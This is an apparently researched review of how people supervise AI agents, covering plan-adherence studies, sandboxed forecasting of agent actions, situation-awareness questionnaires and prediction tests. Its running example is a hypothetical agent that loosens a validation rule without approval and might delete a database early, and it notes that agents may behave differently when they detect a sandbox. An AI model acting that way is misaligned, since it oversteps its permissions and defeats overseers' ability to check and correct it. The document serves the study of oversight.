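Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three openly available models write a plan and then act with the plan in view. The software did not enforce the plan, and the agent chose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out every checkable step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. The ranges below cover the three models.

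| Type of task | All plans kept | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text simulation | 22 to 27% | 37 to 50% | 5 to 21% | 0 to 1% |
| Using recorded websites | 28 to 45% | 25 to 39% | 13 to 31% | 9 to 13% |
| Fixing software | 12 to 25% | 13 to 26% | 4 to 16% | 6 to 21% |
| Using working websites | 42 to 68% | 59 to 69% | 40 to 64% | 18 to 52% |

The abstract gives a range of 22 to 45% for the first three types, but in the detailed results one model stuck to only 12% of its plans for fixing software. The last row is less certain because the paper's text and table conflict on those tasks. In general, agents stuck to longer plans less often, which is a problem for people supervising long runs.

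An agent fails this measure if it swaps two harmless steps, so the low percentages don't mean that most runs went badly wrong. But extra actions don't count against an agent, so one that followed version 1 of the copying plan and also loosened the rule would pass. Even people find adherence hard to judge. When two annotators checked 100 of the household runs, they agreed only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the program agreed with them about as well. The models tested were also not the strongest available.

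Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which agents based on four models tried to fix software faults. Here the researchers supplied the plan, so the results concern obedience to instructions and not whether agents keep their own promises. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, fix it and test the fix. The researchers scored each run on coverage (the share of planned phases that occurred), order (the share that first occurred in the right order) and fidelity (the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases either planned or performed). They combined the scores as follows:

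compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that goes straight from finding the code to fixing it, and then stops, scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, for a compliance of about 0.63. If the agent instead completes all three steps of version 1 in order but adds one unplanned kind of action, such as the overnight copy, it scores 1, 1 and 0.75, for a reassuring compliance of 0.91. An average like this is useful for comparing models, but it hides a single important departure from the plan.

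Three of the four models tended to skip the step of reproducing the fault. GPT-5 mini did so mostly on easier problems, where skipping may be sensible. When the researchers moved this step to after the fix, another model, Devstral-small, often kept to its usual order anyway. An agent's habits can therefore predict its next action better than the plan it was given. Repeating the plan every five steps improved compliance for one model and left it about the same for the others, while success rates rose for all four. Designers can use such reminders but still need to check what the agent does.

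Software can instead make the plan binding by giving the agent one step at a time. When Oota and colleagues did this with a plan divided into subgoals, one model's success on household tasks rose from 48% to 84%. A binding plan is a better forecast of the order of events, but agents finished every step of these plans in only 30 to 41% of household tasks before reaching the limit on actions. Another language model rated the plans, but its ratings had almost no correlation with whether the agents completed the tasks.

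### Forecasting by running copies of the agent

A more direct way to forecast what the agent will do is to let copies of it continue and count what they do. The software saves the state of the run at one moment, including the agent's working context, its plan, the files and the databases. It then restores this state several times in a sandbox, an isolated environment where actions don't affect anything outside. Each copy continues for a fixed period, and a program checks whether a chosen outcome occurred. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the copies can act differently even though they start from the same state.

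One continuation isn't enough, because its result may be a fluke. Liu and colleagues found 96 cases in which an agent failed to fix a fault with a plan but then fixed it without one. When they repeated the runs to allow for chance, only 31 of these cases held up.

Suppose the software saves the overnight copy at 03:00 and runs 20 continuations. In 7 of them the agent deletes the old database itself, perhaps to free disk space, without waiting for the job at 08:00. The estimated probability p is 7/20, or 35%. With n continuations and z = 1.96, a standard formula for a 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

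(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 7 out of 20, this gives about 18% to 57%. More continuations narrow the interval slowly.

| Continuations | Deletions | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 16% |
| 20 | 7 | 35% | 18 to 57% |
| 100 | 35 | 35% | 26 to 45% |
| 400 | 140 | 35% | 30 to 40% |

For an irreversible action, the supervisor doesn't need the precision of the last row, because even an 18% chance of deletion is reason enough to remove the agent's permission to delete. The first row is easier to misread, because 20 safe continuations don't establish that the agent is safe. If the true probability of deletion were 3%, all 20 continuations would still be safe about 54% of the time. A display should therefore show "0 of 20, could be as high as 16%" instead of "no risk found".

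The supervisor can also read one of the seven continuations to see what led to the deletion. This may reveal a cause that is easy to remove, such as a nearly full disk. After fixing it, the supervisor should run a new set of continuations, since the old estimate no longer applies.

### What the sandbox misses and what it costs

The interval covers only chance variation between continuations. It assumes that they are independent and that the sandbox behaves like the real environment. If the software turns off randomness in the model's answers, 20 continuations will be nearly identical and provide little more information than one.

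A sandbox can't fully reproduce events outside the agent's control. New records may arrive after 03:00, a colleague may answer a message, or a website may change. If the sandbox replays stored responses from outside services, it can miss an error that would change what the real agent does. The agent may also notice signs that it is in a sandbox and act differently. For scheduled events such as the 08:00 deletion, the copies need the right clock and the same schedule, or the forecast will omit those events.

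The copies must also have no working passwords or connections to live systems. Otherwise the software could delete the real database while estimating the risk of deletion. The basic practice is familiar, as Dhanorkar and colleagues mention a developer who experimented with agents in a sandbox because nobody could be certain how they would behave. But a sandbox used for forecasting must be realistic as well as isolated, and each added connection to the outside makes it more realistic but less isolated.

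Cost limits how often a supervisor can use the method. The agent in the spending example costs 100 dollars an hour, so 20 one-hour continuations would cost 2,000 dollars, twice the cap for its whole run. Running the copies at the same time saves hours but not money. The real agent also has to wait for the result or carry on without it. If it carries on at normal speed and the forecast for the next hour takes an hour to compute, the supervisor gets the forecast too late, when that hour is already over.

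Running copies of the agent ahead therefore takes the least computing when it is done just before a step that nobody can undo, with the real agent paused. The software can end each copy's run as soon as the outcome is settled, and can stop all the runs early if the first few show an unacceptable risk. For routine steps, using a record of what agents did in similar runs takes much less computing.

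## Questioning supervisors while they monitor

A change table, a plan view or a forecast helps only if the supervisor takes in what it shows. Researchers can check this by interrupting people at work and asking them questions with known answers. The two main methods come from research on measuring the situation awareness of pilots and air traffic controllers.

### Freezing the simulation

Endsley designed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) around her three levels of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection. Researchers work with experts to identify what a person needs to know to do the job, and write questions about it. During the test, they stop the simulation at a moment the participant can't predict and blank every display. They ask about present values, what those values mean and what will happen next. Afterwards they compare the answers with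 the simulator's records or, where a question calls for judgment, with the answers of experts who know the full situation.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which synthesises 14 earlier reviews, recommends three to five practice trials and at least two or three freezes per scenario. The freezes should come at random intervals of 3 to 6 minutes, with none in the first 3 minutes. Each should last no more than 2 minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. Researchers should also score the three levels separately. A combined score could be the same for someone who remembers every value but misunderstands them all and someone who understands the situation but has missed a value, even though they need different displays.

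### Asking while the display stays visible

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), developed by Francis Durso and colleagues, the task continues and the screen stays on during questioning. An assessor signals, often by telephone, that a question is waiting. The participant accepts when they have time, then answers one question, looking at the display if necessary. The assessor records whether the answer is right and how long it took. The assessor also records the delay before the participant accepted, as a separate sign of how busy they were.

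SPAM is based on the idea that people don't need to keep everything in their heads. A controller who can't recall an aircraft's altitude but can find it in a second knows enough to do the job. In Pierce, Strybel and Vu's *Comparing Situation Awareness Measurement Techniques in a Low Fidelity Air Traffic Control* (2008), the time people took to answer predicted their performance on a simple control task better than the accuracy of their answers did.

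SAGAT and SPAM could lead to opposite conclusions about a history display. A change table is meant to spare people from remembering what happened, but a SAGAT freeze hides the table along with everything else. A supervisor who relies on the table might therefore do badly under SAGAT and well under SPAM. SAGAT is the better test of whether the supervisor has already noticed the rule change at 03:30. SPAM is the better test of whether they can find it when asked, though that ability helps little if they never think to look.

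### Why feeling informed is different

It is much easier to ask people how aware they feel. The best-known self-rating is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which people fill in after a task. In its short form, they rate the demand on their attention (D), the attention they had available (S, for supply) and their understanding (U). The score is

U − (D − S)

Suppose two supervisors of the overnight copy rate each item from 1 to 7. The first sees a quiet dashboard, believes all is well, and answers D = 2, S = 6 and U = 6. The second has found the rule change, is working out which records are suspect, and answers D = 6, S = 6 and U = 5. The first scores 10 and the second scores 5, although the second knows far more about the run. The formula gives higher scores when the work feels easy, and people can't rate their ignorance of something they have never noticed.

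Most of the studies covered by *Measuring Situation Awareness* found no significant correlation between people's ratings of their own awareness on SART and their scores on questions with known answers. Self-ratings were more closely related to confidence and workload, and people may rate their awareness higher because the task happened to turn out well. The ratings can still help compare people's confidence with their knowledge.

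People who oversee AI agents show the same gap. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants reviewed agents' work. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but how often they found defects varied substantially. They ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had.

### What happened when the automation failed

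Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) used questions with known answers to study how automation affects the person supervising it. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialist rules. The experiment compared five levels of automation.

| Level | Who made the decision |
|---|---|
| Manual | The person, without help |
| Decision support | The person, after seeing the system's recommendations |
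| Consensual | The system, if the person agreed |
| Monitored | The system, unless the person vetoed it |
| Full automation | The system, with no role for the person |

The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide by themselves. The researchers measured how long the decision took. They also asked participants what information they had seen, to test perception, and what it meant for the decision, to test comprehension.

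Comprehension was lower with automation, but perception was not. People who had been working with full automation were also the slowest to decide after the failure. Intermediate levels of automation, which kept people involved in the decision, did less harm. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it. Inattention fits the results less well, because inattentive people should also have done worse on the perception questions.

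The supervisor at 07:00 is in a similar position. If the researchers had asked only about displayed values, they would have concluded that automation did no harm. But the experiment measured a delay on a fairly simple task, so it can't show how much worse a supervisor's decisions would be after a long, complicated run.

In later studies, automation affected different levels of situation awareness and did not always reduce it. When helmsmen steered a simulated ship, automated navigation and high workload each lowered SAGAT scores, and projection fell the most. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people performed a dynamic control task and had higher awareness when the computer chose between options. But they recovered less well from failures if the computer had also been carrying out the actions. So a supervisor may understand a process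 but be out of practice at running it.

### Endsley's comparison of SAGAT and SPAM

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared the two methods across published studies. Endsley invented SAGAT and the theory it is based on, so she has a stake in the result. In the table below, sensitivity is the share of studies in which a method detected a difference the researchers had expected, such as one between two displays.

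| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.5% of 152 studies; 94% of the 64 that used the method as intended | 64% |
| Average correlation with performance, in the results she selected | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Studies in which asking the questions harmed performance or raised workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |

On these figures, SAGAT is more sensitive and less disruptive, and the two methods predict performance about equally well. But there are problems with how Endsley selected and scored the results. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) point out that her averages left out correlations that were not at least marginally significant. They reanalysed 38 of the 46 papers, using all 241 reported correlations between awareness and performance. The average fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and about 222 of the 241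 correlations were below Endsley's average. The change was smaller for SPAM than for SAGAT.

Endsley also gave a paper full marks for predicting performance if it contained a single significant result, however many others it reported. Bakdash and colleagues show how easily this happens. With a true correlation of 0.29 and 24 participants, the typical number in these studies, one test has a 41% chance of reaching significance. If a paper reports three independent tests, the chance that at least one does is

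1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

The sensitivity figures rely on the same kind of scoring, which may favour SAGAT. Researchers using SAGAT as intended analyse each level or question separately, so a study has many chances to find a difference. With ten independent comparisons and no real difference, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold is about 40%. This could explain some of the gap between 94% and 64%, but the published figures don't show how much.

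Endsley defended her selection by arguing that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every kind of performance. This is true, but she treated a result as relevant because it was significant, which guarantees a favourable answer. Researchers can avoid this by deciding beforehand which question should predict which action. In a test based on the overnight copy, for example, they might predict that people who know about the rule change will be more likely to postpone the deletion.

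In a larger meta-analysis, Bakdash and colleagues (2021) combined 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers. The average was 0.26, so differences in awareness account for only about 7% of the variation in performance. A single result could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which covers 87 studies, describes the association as moderate and positive. Designers therefore can't assume that a display that improves supervisors' answers also improves what they do, and they need to measure both.

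### Objections and replies

SAGAT may reward a good memory. Endsley replies that studies have found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory. That makes it less likely that people with better memories score higher, but it doesn't address Durso's point that people may sensibly leave information on the screen instead of memorizing it.

Both methods also interrupt the work they are meant to measure. Endsley found no study in which SAGAT freezes harmed performance, but there were only 11 studies, all small, and they could easily have missed a modest effect. The evidence on SPAM is mixed. Performance declined under live questions in the experiment by Pierce and colleagues, and Zhang (2016) found that student controllers did worse just after a question than just before it, even though they had signalled that they were ready. But *Online Tools of Situation Awarenness*, a page from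 California State University, Long Beach, reports that Bacon and Strybel found no effect on how quickly people detected unusual events. Letting people postpone a question reduces the disruption but creates another problem, because they tend to answer at quiet moments, when they probably know most about what is going on.

A question can also reveal what matters. A supervisor who hears "Has the validation rule changed?" will probably check the rule, even if they wouldn't have thought to do so themselves. Nadine Sarter and David Woods raised this concern about SAGAT in 1995. Researchers can reduce the problem by also asking about things that stayed the same, and by not counting anything a participant discovers after being asked.

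Whoever writes the questions must judge what supervisors need to know. Air traffic control has fairly stable goals, so experts can list most of what a controller needs to know. Nobody has such a list for supervising AI agents, whose tasks vary widely. A high score shows only that supervisors knew what the question writer thought was important.

Some critics doubt that situation awareness explains anything. John Flach warned in 1995 that the explanation can become circular when investigators attribute an operator's mistake to lost awareness, then cite the mistake as evidence that awareness was lost. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that the term relabels a failure without identifying the process behind it, and that claims about it are hard to disprove. Dekker later added that investigators can use "loss of situation awareness" to blame people after an accident.

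Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that awareness can be measured separately from performance, by comparing what a person believes with the true state of the world. SAGAT and SPAM do this, so they avoid the circular reasoning Flach described. A participant can answer every question correctly and still make a bad decision. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection is harder to dismiss, because almost no single result could disprove a theory that says only that awareness makes good performance more likely. Designers can avoid much of this dispute by reporting the results for each question separately. A finding such as "four of 20 supervisors knew that the rule had changed" is useful whether or not one accepts the theory.

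### Six questions about the overnight copy

Suppose participants study the 07:00 dashboard in a simulation, with the clock stopped, and then answer six questions.

| Period | Question | Correct answer | Can they answer it from the snapshot display? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | What was the highest skip rate during the night, and when? | About 9 per thousand, shortly before 03:30 | No |
| Past | Is the validation rule the same as when the copy began? If not, when did it change? | No, it changed at 03:30 | No |
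| Present | What share of records is the agent skipping now? | 0.4% | Yes |
| Present | What does "all checks passing" establish about the records now being copied? | They satisfy the loosened rule, but may fail the original one | No, the words are visible but the rule behind them is not |
| Future | At its average pace so far, when will the copy finish? | About 07:42 | No, the start time is missing |
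| Future | What is scheduled for 08:00, and what may be impossible afterwards? | Deletion of the old database; copying doubtful records again from the originals | No |

With the snapshot display, supervisors can fully answer only one of the six questions. A list of changes would let them answer both questions about the past and, if it included the text of the rule, the second question about the present. They would need a forecast and a schedule to answer the two questions about the future.

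Participants should be allowed to answer "I can't tell from this display." For five of these questions, that is the best answer a participant with only the snapshot can give. It is better than a confident "yes" to the question about the rule, because participants who know they lack information may look for it. Researchers should also ask the questions before showing the display, because a participant who arranged the deletion already knows about 08:00, and that knowledge should not be credited to the display.

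This set of questions is unfair to the snapshot display because most of them are about something it leaves out. In a real comparison, people who did not design either display should write the questions, starting from the decision the supervisor has to make. They should also include some questions about what did not change, such as whether the agent is still writing to the right database. Otherwise participants can score well by assuming that everything has gone wrong.

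### Why standard questions neglect the past

A typical SAGAT set would include the two questions about the present and the two about the future, but probably neither about the past. SAGAT questions follow Endsley's three levels, none of which deals separately with the past. Most of the correct answers also come from the simulator's state at the moment of the freeze, whereas questions about the past require a record of earlier events.

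There is also a theoretical reason. SPAM sets include some questions about past events, and Endsley has argued that these may measure memory rather than awareness. The criticism makes some sense for a controller, who may no longer need to know where an aircraft was ten minutes ago, but less for the overnight copy, where the supervisor still needs to know what happened at 03:30. The supervisor wasn't there at the time, so the question tests what they learned from the display rather than whether they remember the event.

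### Using these methods with AI agents

In recent work on agents, Sun and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues both cite Endsley's 1995 theory and her experiment with Kiris. It is unclear whether anyone has yet used SAGAT or SPAM with supervisors of language-model agents. Most of the agent studies described earlier measured correct final judgments, time, confidence or opinions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluations of oversight measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery. These measures are mostly outcomes, which would show that a supervisor missed the rule change but not whether the supervisor never saw it or saw it but misunderstood it.

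The AgentGUI experiment came closest to SPAM, because people answered timed questions with the display in front of them. But the runs had already finished, and people had no task other than answering the questions. In SPAM, people answer while doing their ordinary work, so their speed partly reflects what they already know.

Freezing should be easier with agents than with aircraft, because researchers can replay a recorded run and stop it anywhere without endangering anyone. In live work, pausing the agent would not stop the 08:00 deletion, so sending a SPAM question as a chat message would be safer. The recommended gap of 3 to 6 minutes between freezes suits a simulated flight, but in an eight-hour run it would mean at least 80 interruptions. Researchers could shorten the quiet periods of a recorded run, or ask only when a supervisor returns and says they are ready to act. Researchers should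 still ask some questions when nothing has gone wrong, or participants will learn to treat each question as an alarm.

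## Testing whether supervisors can predict and reconstruct

Most standard questions about situation awareness concern a single moment. Researchers can test whether supervisors understand the trajectory of a run by asking them to mark events as it unfolds, reconstruct it afterwards, or predict what the agent will do next. Marking is also useful before any display exists, because it helps designers decide what to show.

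### Marking events as they happen

The marking task comes from the psychologist Darren Newtson, who used it in the 1970s to study how people perceive ordinary behaviour. Viewers watch a video and press a key whenever one meaningful unit of activity ends and another begins. They decide for themselves what counts as a unit. In *Fandom Biases Retrospective Judgments Not Perception*, the researchers told people watching a football match that there was no right or wrong way to divide it. In *Knowledge-based intervention improves older adult recognition memory for novel activity*, anyone who marked fewer than three units in a practice video had to repeat it, so that everyone would work at a similar level of detail.

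*PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* measured agreement by dividing each video into one-second intervals and calculating the share of the group that pressed the button in each. It then correlated each person's presses with those shares and rescaled the result so that people who pressed unusually often or rarely were not at a disadvantage. Earlier studies using the method had found that people tend to press at similar moments.

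With only two observers, a simpler measure is enough. *The semantic structure of events consistently influences episodic memory recall over time* uses precision (the share of one person's marks that the other also made), recall (the share of the other person's marks that the first also made) and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). Suppose one database administrator marks four moments in the overnight copy and a second marks only two of those, 02:10 and 03:30. Precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.67.

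Human-factors researchers have adapted the task for experts watching changing data from their own field, where an event may be a pattern a newcomer would not recognise. A designer could do the same for AI agents by showing several experienced administrators the overnight log and the skip rate at compressed speed. The designer would then ask the experts what they saw at each moment they marked and what they had expected instead. The display should include the moments that most of the experts mark, and the designer should look more closely at any that only one marks, since that expert may have had an expectation the others lacked.

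Event marks can also help designers decide how much detail to show. In *IBES*, a tool that uses event marking to create instructions, people marked the same videos coarsely and finely. On average, they divided one video into 4.6 coarse or 12.0 fine segments, and another into 6.1 coarse or 18.1 fine segments. A history display could list the coarse events and let the supervisor open each one to see the fine events inside it.

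The main weakness of marking is that experts can all miss the same thing. If the edit at 03:30 is labeled a correction in the log, all eight administrators may leave it unmarked, which would count as perfect agreement. The designer can ask them to mark the run again once they know how it ended. Marks that appear only the second time show what the experts missed and a display would need to point out, although hindsight will make some of those moments look more obvious than they were.

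### Reconstructing a run

How people divide an activity into events predicts how well they recall it later, according to *Attentional profiles linked to event segmentation are robust to missing information*. In *Knowledge-based intervention improves older adult recognition memory for novel activity*, giving older adults relevant knowledge helped them recognise what they had seen but didn't change their memory for its order. A reconstruction test should therefore measure memory for order separately.

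The reconstruction test should begin with an open request, such as "Tell me what happened overnight", because a more specific question would reveal to the supervisor what matters. The supervisor then puts a shuffled set of events in order, names the turning point and explains it.

For the overnight copy, the events might be these:

1. Skipping rises.
2. The detector raises an alarm.
3. The agent loosens the rule.
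4. Skipping returns to normal.

When supervisors put four events in order, a simple score is the share of the six pairs they order correctly. Random guessing would get half of them right on average. A supervisor who swaps only the last two events, placing the agent's edit after the problem went away, scores five out of six, or 83%, but wrongly concludes that the problem went away by itself. Researchers should decide beforehand which pairs matter for understanding cause and effect, and report those pairs separately.

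A turning point is the event after which the supervisor needs to act differently. Here it is the edit at 03:30, because records copied after it are suspect. Choosing 02:10, when the failing records began to arrive, is also defensible, so scoring should give more weight to the explanation than to the time. A checklist for the explanation might contain four facts: records were failing, the agent loosened the rule without approval, fewer records were skipped as a result, and nobody yet knows whether the failing records are damaged. Raters who don't know which display the person used should also count false statements, such as "the agent repaired the records".

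Finally, the supervisor recounts the run, as the receiver in a hospital handover repeats back what they were told. In a test, the listener could be someone who has never seen the run and who then answers the same questions. If the listener answers correctly, the supervisor's account was complete enough to act on. The result also depends on how well the supervisor explains things, so it can only supplement the other scores.

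People's later accounts of an event can be slanted in ways that the marks they made during it are not. The football study's title reports that allegiance to a team biased people's later judgments of a match but not their perception of it. A supervisor who chose the agent, or who will be blamed for a delay, has a similar stake in how the agent's work is described, so researchers should score reconstructions against the log and not against another person's recollection.

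### Forward and counterfactual simulation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines "simulatability" as how accurately a person can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. Researchers who study explanations of AI test it in two ways.

In forward simulation, a person sees a situation and predicts what the system will do. The supervisor of the overnight copy might learn that a new batch with many failing records is coming, and predict whether the agent will set it aside, stop and ask, or loosen the rule again. In counterfactual simulation, the person learns what the system did and predicts what it would have done if something had been different. For example, the supervisor might predict whether the agent would still have loosened the rule if the file containing it had been read-only.

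Forward predictions are easy to score, because researchers can stop a recorded run, collect the predictions and play the rest. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) used this procedure with agents that followed a script in a simple grid world. People watched three complete runs by an agent and the beginning of a fourth, then predicted the agent's next five steps. Researchers can't score a counterfactual prediction from a recording, so they have to change one thing and run the agent again. They can do this by making the rule file read-only in the saved states described earlier before the copies continue. They can then compare the supervisor's predicted probability with how often the copies loosen the rule.

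A supervisor needs both abilities. Forward prediction tells them whether to intervene, and counterfactual prediction tells them which intervention would work.

### Predicting a game-playing agent

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested forward prediction with 124 people who had no training in AI. Participants watched an agent that had learned a simple strategy game by trial and error. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack an object in one of four quadrants of the map. Participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. One group saw heat maps of the parts of the map that influenced the agent most, another saw bars showing the agent's estimated rewards for each option, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

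At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. Those who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. Only eight people noticed that the agent greatly overestimated the risk of harming its own side, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

Predictions did not improve over the session in any group. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, such as attacking an enemy elsewhere instead of rescuing a friend, no group predicted better than random guessing. At three decision points, people with no explanations predicted best, apparently because they could apply a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", and people with both explanations predicted worst. At four others, at least 75% of the people without explanations were already right.

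A researcher who had collected only descriptions would have recommended showing both explanations, even though the predictions gave little reason to show either. Participants saw only 14 decisions in a small game, so they may have needed more practice before better understanding could improve their predictions.

Other researchers tried to choose better examples for people to learn from. Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm (2018) selects short clips of an agent's behaviour from a long record. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes the result formally as k clips, each containing l consecutive states and the actions the agent took in them. HIGHLIGHTS picks the clips around important states, where the choice of action makes a big difference to the outcome. With an agent that has learned the value Q(s, a) of taking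 action a in state s, a common measure of importance is

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum are over the available actions. If every action is about equally good, the state is unimportant. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also makes the clips more varied, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

User studies cited in *I Don't Think So* (2021) found that the clips helped people understand what agents could do. But the paper points out that two agents may act alike in the most important states and differ greatly elsewhere, so their summaries can make a weak agent look like a strong one. Language-model agents also don't normally assign a value to each possible action, so a designer would need another measure of importance, such as whether the step can be undone. That measure would select the 08:00 deletion but might miss an edit to a rule.

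### People predicting language models

Few studies have people predict an agent's next steps. The closest is *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), in which 16 users of coding agents provided recordings of their own sessions. Each participant ranked three agents, read replays in which those agents did the recorded work, and then ranked them again. Fourteen changed their ranking, and 10 changed their first choice. Participants also reported learning when a cheaper model would be enough, how the agents' ways of working differed and how to steer them.

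These people already used coding agents, yet their expectations changed after they read whole runs. This doesn't show that their new rankings were better. Testing that would require giving the agents fresh tasks from the same users and checking which ranking came closer to the results. The replays were also partly artificial. A new agent does different things, so the user's recorded replies no longer fit, and a language model played the user instead, using a list of what the real user had wanted and what had prompted each request. In a separate test on recorded conversations, the model's single replies scored 53 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones, and about half of its replays included a request for extra work that the real user had never made.

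In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a counterfactual test with 28 people and GPT-4. Participants read a yes-or-no question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, then predicted the model's answer to the changed version. They were asked to ignore their own opinion of the right answer. They predicted first without an explanation, then with the model's explanation of its original answer. The test used 100 questions for each kind of change.

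| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Quantifier changed ("all birds" to "some birds") | 82% | 84% |
| Underlying assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Rewritten by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

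After people saw the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose by two percentage points. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but they helped only slightly. The rise in confidence is more worrying for oversight, though some of it may have come from considering the questions a second time, since people always answered first without the explanation.

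The participants' comments show that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also decided the changed question, and that participants did poorly when the change concerned something the explanation had not mentioned. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from this how the model would answer about police officers. When an assumption was reversed, participants did worse than chance with or without an explanation, which suggests that they were applying a wrong rule rather than just guessing.

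How much explanations help people predict a model also depends on the task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* that explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news, but left much room for improvement when it gave medical suggestions. They suspect that this kind of test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones; supervising an agent involves both skill and knowledge.

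Testing people is slow, so many researchers have another language model make the predictions instead. This is risky for display design, because a display that passes or fails with a model could do the opposite with human supervisors. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved the accuracy of two model judges by about 15 and 31 percentage points on average, far more than they improved people's, and model and human answers matched only about 60% of the time. A model may also be able to predict another model's output without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* examines this problem. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), ordinary explanations did not help five model predictors. Explanations from specially trained models helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

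### Scoring a forecast

A yes-or-no prediction hides how sure the person was. It is better to ask for a probability and use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o:

(p − o)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two supervisors estimate the chance that the old database will be deleted by 08:05 if nobody intervenes, and it is deleted. The supervisor who said 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and the one who said 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If the database had survived, they would have scored 0.64 and 0.09. A supervisor can do well on a single forecast by luck, so researchers average the scores over many forecasts.

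The average score means little without a baseline, which is usually a base-rate forecast. This forecast ignores the details of each run and always gives the frequency of the event in similar runs. If an event happens in a quarter of runs, always saying 25% scores 0.1875 on average. A score of 0.19 may sound low, but a supervisor who gets it has learned nothing from the display that improves the forecast.

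*rTaste* (2026) made this comparison, although its forecasters were language models. Research agents designed small experiments and predicted the results. Their error was 0.192, 20% below the base-rate forecast's 0.240. The average forecast of six outside models had an even lower error, 0.179, although those models had not designed the experiments and were given only the research paper that the experiments started from and the five registrations the agent had filed. The base rate came from other groups of experiments, which is good practice because a rate calculated from the scored cases already reflects their results.

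Researchers also need to choose the right event to predict. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues for predicting the chance that the whole run will succeed, given its history so far, rather than the next step, since several may be valid. It warns that a score pooled over different tasks and stages can make people or models seem to have foresight when they know only that hard tasks often fail. A fairer base rate uses runs of the same task at the same stage.

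### An experiment with matched runs

An experiment could test whether showing the trajectory helps people supervise. It would compare three displays: a snapshot, a history with a change table linked to the log entries, and the same history plus a forecast. The forecast would give the expected finish, scheduled actions and a risk estimate based on similar runs. All participants could also open the raw log, as they could at work, so the displays would differ in what they make easy to see.

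The runs come in matched versions that look identical on the snapshot display when the supervisor returns. In the unhealthy version of the overnight copy, the agent loosens the rule without approval and lets damaged records through. In the healthy version, a colleague inspects the failing records at 03:30, finds that they are good foreign addresses and approves the looser rule. Both histories contain a rule change, so participants can't succeed by treating every listed event as a fault.

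Each participant uses one display to supervise eight different runs, two of them unhealthy. Every run has a healthy and an unhealthy version, and no participant sees both. The researchers rotate the versions so that each run is unhealthy for a quarter of the people in each group. Before starting, participants watch several complete practice runs. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that people new to agents did not know what to expect and formed their ideas from whatever the agents produced. Without practice, the experiment would partly measure that confusion.

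A trial would go like this:

1. The participant reads the task and the approved plan, then does unrelated work while the run proceeds.
2. The participant returns, with five minutes left before an irreversible step. They may inspect records, postpone the step or let it go ahead. Postponing costs part of their bonus.
3. The simulation stops and the display disappears. The participant states how likely it is that their decision was right.
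4. The participant reconstructs the run, then estimates the chance that damage would have become permanent if nobody had intervened.

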